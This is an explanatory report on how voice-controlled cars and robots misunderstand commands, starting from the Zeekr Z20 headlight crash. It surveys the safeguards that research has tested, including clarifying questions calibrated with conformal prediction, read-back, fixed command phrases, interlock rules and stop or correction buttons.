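Collections of incidents make it easier to find cases like the Z20's, but they share the weaknesses of the news reports they draw on. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers reports of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, OECD's *Nio Recalls Over 246,000 EVs Due to AI-Related Software Malfunction* (2026), describes a fault that could black out a car's instruments and control screen. The fault is unrelated to voice control, but in a car whose headlight switch is on the screen, such a blackout could also leave the driver unable to turn on the headlights.

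The entry consists of a short AI-generated summary and an explanation of why the monitor counts the case as an incident or hazard. Such summaries help readers find cases but can't establish what caused them. For example, a summary based on Caixin's account of the Z20 would record a misinterpreted command, although the recogniser may have misheard it. A count of entries by cause would then depend on how journalists worded their reports.

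The number of articles about a case can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Most of what the public knows about this crash comes from one driver, one dashcam and one company statement. World Journal and 吳 both draw on the Chinese newspaper Dahe Daily, the first for the company's response and the second for the driver's story. Ismail and InsideEVs both rely on the website CnEVPost for the owners' tests.

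Calculating an accident rate requires the number of commands as well as a complete list of accidents. If every car that got voice control in China in 2025 received one command a day, the total would be about 7 billion commands a year. One crash among that many would be an excellent record, but the Z20 crash became known because a camera was running and the video spread, so others may have gone unreported. Nobody knows what share of such crashes reaches the news. If it is only one in a hundred, there were a hundred crashes.

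Near misses are even more likely to go unrecorded. The owners who knew about the Z20's fault had worked out how to get their headlights back, so presumably some of them had lost their headlights before the crash. The company, or at least other drivers, could have learned from their experience, but the wider public heard of it only after someone crashed.

Carmakers that keep logs may be able to find some of these cases by looking for voice commands that the driver reversed within a few seconds, for example when the headlights went off and came straight back on. Some of those drivers will have changed their minds, and the search would miss anyone who couldn't find the switch. But few people turn off their headlights on a dark motorway on purpose, so even a handful of such cases would be a reason to listen to the recordings.

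## Trials of safeguards for voice control

A carmaker that finds dangerous misunderstandings in its logs can make the car ask before acting, repeat the order aloud, accept only certain phrases, refuse some actions, or let the driver undo a mistake quickly. Robot builders have the same options, and researchers have tested some of them much more thoroughly than others.

### When to ask

Suppose someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there are two bowls on the counter, an example from Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is wrong, C the cost of a mistake and c the cost of asking. If the answer settles the matter, the robot should ask when

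p × C > c

If both bowls are plastic, the robot might heat the wrong person's soup. If that is 50 times as bad as having to answer a question, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above 1/50, or 2%. If one bowl is metal, a mistake could start a fire. The threshold falls to 0.01% if that is 10,000 times as bad as having to answer a question.

No confidence score in these trials is reliable enough to justify acting at that threshold. By the 3/p rule used earlier, testers would need to see about 30,000 such commands without a mistake to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.01%. For actions this dangerous, a robot needs an interlock, a fixed rule that doesn't depend on a confidence score.

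Asking every time wouldn't be enough either, because the person may answer wrongly or the robot may mishear the answer. *CAPTURE* (2026), which deals with AI assistants that remember their users' preferences, includes this possibility in the calculation. If a share e of the answers is wrong and the robot simply does what it is told, it should ask when

p > c/C + e

If 5% of answers are wrong, the threshold for the soup rises from 2% to 7%. For the metal bowl, asking still leaves a 5% chance of a fire. A robot can do better by combining the answer with the information it already had, for instance by asking again when an answer seems unlikely.

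The seriousness of a possible mistake seems to have little effect on whether people ask for clarification. In *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026), 118 people imagined being given an order and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to respond in various ways. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. Across the scenarios, having two options instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points, but a third option made no further difference. When a mistake would be more serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, the rating rose by only about 4 points. A robot that copied people in this would ask which cabinet to open almost as readily as which door to break down.

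A robot can sometimes avoid asking a clarifying question. In another experiment by Tsvilodub and colleagues, 125 people chose how a bartender should answer "What drinks do you have?" When participants didn't know what the customer liked, they tended to list every drink if the menu was short and to ask a clarifying question if it was long. Similarly, if there are only two screwdrivers, a robot told to fetch "the screwdriver" could bring both.

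### How KnowNo decides

The rule requires an estimate of p, and language models are often confident when they are wrong. KnowNo, the method that Ren and colleagues propose, corrects for this by checking the model's scores against examples with known answers. It works in four steps:

1. A language model receives the instruction and a list of the objects in view, and writes four possible next actions, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth option, E, for anything not listed.
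2. The model gives each letter a probability, which serves as its score.
3. The software keeps every action that scores at or above a threshold.
4. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. If several are left, the robot asks the person to choose.

Suppose the threshold is 0.2. If "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" scores 0.55 and the same action with the metal bowl scores 0.35, both remain options and the robot asks which bowl to use. If they score 0.9 and 0.06, the robot picks up the plastic bowl without asking.

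The threshold comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. For each of 400 example scenarios, the researchers recorded the score that the model gave to the right action. In the simplest version, a builder who wants the right action to survive step 3 at least 85% of the time ranks these scores from highest to lowest and uses the 341st as the threshold. A new scenario from the same source is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 401 positions in the ranking, so its right action reaches the threshold with a probability of at least 341/401, or just over 85%. In general, for a chosen failure rate ε,

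P(the right action is among those kept) ≥ 1 − ε

Ren and colleagues used a somewhat stricter threshold to allow for an unlucky set of examples. If people always answer correctly and the robot can carry out every action, the robot also completes at least a fraction 1 − ε of its tasks.

This works even if the model's scores are poor, because a worse model just leads to more questions. In the kitchen test below, replacing the language model with GPT-3.5 raised the share of scenarios that needed a question from 67% to 86%, but the plans still met the target.

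The table compares KnowNo with a simpler method, which adds up the model's scores without correcting them, and with a robot that never asks for help. In the first test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly stated preferences, with a target success rate of 75%. In the second, a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%.

| Test | Method | Tasks completed | Trials with a question |
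|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting food | Uncorrected scores | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting food | Never asks | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Uncorrected scores | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 51% | 0% |

Asking greatly improved the success rate, but the robot needed help in most trials. In the kitchen, 87% of its plans were right, so the shortfall from 85% to 76% came from errors in carrying them out. The researchers had made many of the instructions ambiguous on purpose, so a robot in ordinary use should need to ask less often. For comparison, *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that clarification makes up about 11% of conversations in which one person follows another's instructions.

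The guarantee is also too weak for dangerous actions. With 400 examples, the method can guarantee at most 400/401, or 99.75%, which still allows 25 times as many errors as the threshold for the metal bowl. The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet an 85% target while making most of its mistakes on the commands that matter most.

### When the calibration doesn't fit

The guarantee holds only if new commands come from the same source as the examples. A robot calibrated on tidy written requests may meet someone who says "bung it in the micro". *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, a 2025 paper on learning from people which situations are unsafe for a robot, gives a limit on the damage. If d measures how different the two sources are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap, and N is the number of examples, the failure rate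 rises to at most

ε + (N / (N + 1)) × (2d − d²)

With 400 examples, a target failure rate of 15% and a d of only 0.1, this comes to 34%, so the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to 66%.

Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst case. In *CoFineLLM* (2025), a robot planner still met its 95% target on missions from a different source than its calibration examples. *C-GRPO* (2026) calibrated a language model on school mathematics and tested it on much harder science questions, and its results stayed well above the theoretical minimum. Neither test involved a change from written commands to casual speech, and a builder usually can't measure d before people start using the robot.

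KnowNo can also be of little use even when its calibration examples match the tasks. Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, each with a clear and an ambiguous version. In one pair, the clear task is to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug", while the ambiguous one specifies only "a mug" and the robot can see both a ceramic and a glass one. The researchers calibrated KnowNo and similar methods on 100 examples from the same collection. The methods mostly either asked about every task or never asked.

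With GPT-4, KnowNo kept more options for the ambiguous version in only 16% of pairs. Its best result was 40%, with Llama-3-8B. (The paper's text reports that almost no method reached 10%, which doesn't match its table.) The researchers suspect that GPT models give their first choice such a high score that no other option passes the threshold. All the models tested are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a builder can't assume that a method that worked on simple commands will recognise ambiguity in longer ones.

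Conformal prediction doesn't help if the transcript is wrong. Suppose the speaker says "put the bowl *by* the microwave" and the recogniser writes "put the bowl *in* the microwave". With only one bowl on the counter, the planner has a clear instruction, gives one action a high score and carries it out. Ren and colleagues start from a correct text instruction, so their guarantee doesn't cover mishearing. Calibrating on transcripts from the robot's own recogniser, made with the usual background noise, would at least include such errors.

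### Asking about words the robot misheard

A robot needs to judge the sound as well as the text to catch mishearing. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) built a system that estimates, as each word arrives, whether a cleaner repetition would change the transcript. They trained it on recordings of the same conversations from a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. If the recogniser wrote "in" from the distant recording and "by" from the close one, the system learned to flag that kind of word.

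When the robot finds a doubtful part of the transcript, it asks about only that part, for example, "I didn't catch what you said between 'bowl' and 'microwave'. Could you repeat it?" A language model then uses the reply to correct those words and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged. Repeating a few words takes less time than starting again, and the question shows the speaker that the robot misheard. The people who spoke slowly to Zhang and colleagues' literal robot were not told whether it had misheard them.

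The system is good enough to be useful but misses many errors. In recordings of meetings and dinner parties, it found 10% to 49% of the wrong words, depending on the collection, when its threshold was set so that 70% of the words it flagged were wrong. Repetition cut the word error rate by up to 24%, which would turn a rate of 25% into 19%. Because the tests used existing recordings, they don't show how annoying people would find the interruptions. The system also isn't meant to flag words that sound identical, since hearing "lettuce" again more clearly wouldn't distinguish it from "let us".

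The recogniser can also mishear the reply. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) describes a conversation in which the user corrected a name by spelling it out, "D-U-N-Z-O", and the system wrote "Zoe". In another example, several questions about a garbled financial statement reduced the word error rate from 41.0% to 2.4%. These are selected examples, so they don't show which outcome is more common. Questions that need only a "yes", a "no" or a tap on a screen leave less room for recognition errors.

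### Asking questions that people can answer

A robot also has to choose what to ask about. If there are four mugs on a shelf, two red and two white, asking about colour leaves two candidates, while asking about the words printed on them may leave one. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, measure this with entropy, H, a standard measure of uncertainty:

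information gain = H(before the answer) − H(after the answer, on average)

When the objects are equally likely, H is the logarithm of their number, so four mugs give a starting H of 2 in base 2. The colour question lowers H to 1, a gain of 1, while the question about the printed words lowers it to 0, a gain of 2.

When two questions are equally informative, their system picks the one about the feature that people remember best. In a survey of 1,200 people, this was usually printed text or colour, and size came last. In an online trial, they then showed people pictures of 120 scenes, such as a shelf of books, each with an ambiguous request and a question about it.

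| How the system chose its question | Right object identified |
|---|---|
| Information gain, then ease of recall | 88.5% |
| The AI model wrote any question it liked | 79.4% |
| The AI model chose one feature to ask about | 73.7% |

Even the best questions led to the wrong object 11.5% of the time, although the scenes were selected because one good question could identify the right one. Some of these failures may have come from the software that located the object after the answer. If e in the earlier rule were 11.5%, the threshold for the soup would rise from 2% to 13.5%. A second question could reduce the errors, but the experiment allowed only one.

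For some requests, a robot can find out what to ask by looking around first. In *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable*, Mi, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a robot agent to look around and then ask. Told to bring some snacks from the dining table, it goes to the table, finds bread and two different doughnuts, and asks which the person wants. In simulation, it completed 56.9% of the tasks that required such conversations, more than the leading commercial models the team tested. A physical two-armed robot completed 78.3% of 60 trials, a sample small enough that the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 87%. The two figures aren't comparable, because the physical trials weren't limited to ambiguous requests. In the simulation, another language model played the user, and it was probably more patient and consistent than a person would be.

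Looking around can't help a robot when only the user has the information it needs. In *OntoPlan* (2026), a robot planner had to return coffee cups to "where they originally were" after a party. It asked where that was and succeeded when a real user replied that the cups belonged in the kitchen on another floor, but failed when it received a fixed automatic reply.

All these methods take up the user's time, and how often can depend on details that users never see. *PACT* (2026) compared several ways of prompting a language model to decide when a robot helper should ask. Giving the model a few worked examples often led it to keep asking about tasks, especially after the room or the person changed. A robot that asks this often may be safe in a test, but its owner may later get annoyed and turn the questions off.

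### Reading the order back

In air traffic control, the pilot repeats the controller's instruction and the controller listens for differences, whether or not either of them is in doubt. A robot could likewise say "putting the bowl in the microwave" before moving, so that the speaker can correct "in" to "by". This read-back can catch misunderstandings that KnowNo would miss because the model is confident.

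It works only if the speaker notices the error. If the robot misinterprets a share m of its commands and speakers overlook a share u of the wrong read-backs, the share of commands that it still gets wrong is

m × u

Suppose, using invented values, that a machine misinterprets 4% of orders and that users miss 25% of these errors when the machine reads the orders back. Read-back would then reduce the error rate from 4% to 1%. Rates measured on aviation radio would be a poor substitute for these values, because pilots and controllers have trained for the procedure, use standard phrases and expect to hear instructions repeated. Someone who has heard a household robot repeat fifty orders correctly may stop listening to the read-back.

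A robot's read-back should describe the action it is about to take. A pilot who repeats an altitude correctly usually understands it, but a robot can repeat a command correctly and still misinterpret it. Word-for-word repetition, like a displayed transcript, therefore reveals only mishearing. If the Lynk & Co had answered "turning off all reading lights", the driver would have had no reason to object, whereas "turning off all lights, including the headlights" would have warned him. Describing the action also helps with idioms, because "I'll stop what I'm doing" shows how the robot has interpreted "knock it off", while "knocking it off" does not.

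Limited evidence suggests that people like confirmations from robots. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), some participants said that confirmations helped and that conversations were harder without them. In the recordings, the robot failed to pick up speech at all in 34 cases and misrecognised it in 13. When people expect a read-back, they can tell from silence that they need to repeat the order.

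A machine takes about two seconds to repeat a five-word command, then waits another one or two for an objection. At 100 commands a day, that adds up to between five and seven minutes. The delay makes sense before an action the machine can't undo, but it is a nuisance when someone is switching on a lamp and dangerous when the command is "stop".

### Fixed phrases or free speech

A machine that accepts only a short list of commands has fewer ways to misunderstand them. Designers can choose phrases that sound different from one another, leave out idioms and test every phrase. But people have to know the phrases and use them.

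*Effective and Robust Natural Language Understanding for Human Robot Interaction* (Bastianelli, Castellucci and colleagues, 2014) compared two ways for a household robot to interpret spoken commands. One system used a grammar that listed the allowed sentences. The other combined Google's general speech recogniser with software trained to find actions in ordinary sentences. Both were tested on recordings of three kinds of command: sentences generated from the grammar, free speech from people who knew its vocabulary, and realistic requests collected at a robot competition.

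The table shows how often each system identified the right kind of action, such as bringing or searching. The figures are approximate because they are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Commands | System | Right action | Wrong action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the grammar | Grammar | 77% | 19% | 4% |
| From the grammar | Free speech | 48% | 8% | 44% |
| Known vocabulary, free wording | Grammar | 57% | 26% | 17% |
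| Known vocabulary, free wording | Free speech | 47% | 8% | 45% |
| Realistic requests | Grammar | 7% | 26% | 67% |
| Realistic requests | Free speech | 41% | 13% | 46% |

The grammar identified far more actions correctly when requests used sentences it allowed. With realistic requests it was almost useless, and it often failed to reject what it didn't cover. About a quarter of those requests led to a wrong action, twice as many as with unrestricted speech. This is probably because the recogniser could produce only allowed sentences, so it sometimes turned an unfamiliar request into the nearest allowed one. A system with a restricted vocabulary therefore needs a way to detect requests outside it.

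Getting details right, such as which object to bring and where, was much harder. The grammar scored 42 out of 100 on its own sentences and 2 on realistic requests, while the free-speech system scored 21 and 18. Speech recognisers have improved greatly since 2014, which strengthens the case for free speech in ordinary use, but better recognition doesn't help with a phrase that isn't on the list.

The second group of speakers knew which words the grammar contained, but the recogniser's word error rate rose from 17% to 43% because they combined those words in ways the grammar didn't cover. None of the speakers was in an emergency, so the study doesn't show how well people remember fixed phrases under stress, but it gives little reason to expect someone with a hand caught in a robot's gripper to say the approved sentence.

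Some mistakes do more harm than others, which suggests using both approaches. Stopping by mistake usually wastes a few seconds, so a moving robot should stop for "stop", "wait", "no", "whoa" or a scream, without asking what the person meant. Starting a dangerous machine by mistake can be disastrous, so it makes sense to require an exact phrase that nobody would say by accident. An operator who starts the machine every day has time to learn it. For commands between these extremes, it is probably less trouble to let people speak freely and have the machine ask an occasional question. A language model could also translate free speech into fixed commands, much as Watts and Cui's rules reworded instructions for simulated robots, but it could choose the wrong command.

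### Rules that block an action

A microwave oven already has an interlock, since it won't run with its door open. A robot builder could add a rule about metal bowls, which in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, would be

G ¬(metal inside ∧ microwave on)

G means "at all times" and ¬ means "not". The rule adds no questions and almost no delay, and it works equally well whether the recogniser confused "by" with "in", the planner chose the wrong bowl, or the owner gave a careless order.

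The Zeekr owner's test with "all the lights" showed that the rule has to apply to the physical action rather than the words. The rule also works only if a sensor can recognise metal and someone has thought to include metal. Rules can also block legitimate actions. A robot that may never pick up a knife is safer, but it can't help much with cooking.

Some systems have a language model check the plan instead. Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, give the example of a plan for making tea that pours twice and never adds any tea. Their software translates the task into temporal logic, then has a language model go through the plan a few steps at a time and remove, move or add actions. For "heat water, add tea, serve", the translation is

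F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve)

where F means "at some point". A plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy this formula, so the order of the steps depends on the language model's judgement.

A check like this can find problems that no rule covers, but it can't replace an interlock because the checking model can also be wrong. It won't catch mishearing either. If the recogniser turns "coffee" into "toffee", the software compares a plan for toffee with a request for toffee and finds no mismatch.

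### Buttons for stopping and correcting

When every other check has failed, a person who sees the robot doing the wrong thing can still tell it to stop, but a spoken command relies on the same recogniser that may have caused the mistake. *Interruption Handling for Conversational Robots* (2025) examined seven interruptions that a talking robot handled badly and attributed most of the failures to speech recognition errors. In two cases, the robot kept talking even though the person had used its wake word. A moving robot that missed a spoken command to stop in the same way could injure someone.

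Pressing a button avoids speech recognition altogether. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) tested this with a robot waiter in a mock restaurant. Customers could press a single button on a tablet, which signalled only that something had gone wrong. A language model used the order and a list of the robot's actions so far to work out what the mistake might be, then made a new plan. If the robot had just picked up the wrong drink, for example, it could look for another.

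The robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. The failures without the button came mainly from mishearing the order or mistaking one object for another. Terashima and colleagues attribute the improvement to the button.

The trial's figures suggest that the button accounts for about half of the improvement. Customers pressed it in eight of the 50 tasks, and the robot recovered each time. Without those recoveries, the robot would have completed 35 tasks, or 70%. Corrections can't explain the remaining difference, between 55% and 70%. Each condition had different customers, and a gap of that size between two groups this small could easily arise by chance.

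Rescuing eight of the 15 orders that were going wrong, with one button press each, is still a good result. Apparently every press worked, and the other seven orders failed because nobody pressed the button. Some customers didn't notice the mistake, and others, especially children, noticed it but didn't press. These customers were watching the robot closely at a public event, so someone who sends a robot to another room would catch fewer mistakes.

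The button also seemed to make people more comfortable. On a five-point scale, average anxiety was 3.1 among the 36 questionnaire respondents without the button and 2.2 among the 36 with it, although few of them can have used it.

A correction button works best when the mistake is easy to reverse, like bringing the wrong drink. It shouldn't also serve as the emergency stop, because a language model takes time to work out a new plan and could get it wrong. A stop button should stop the robot at once and keep it still until someone tells it to continue.
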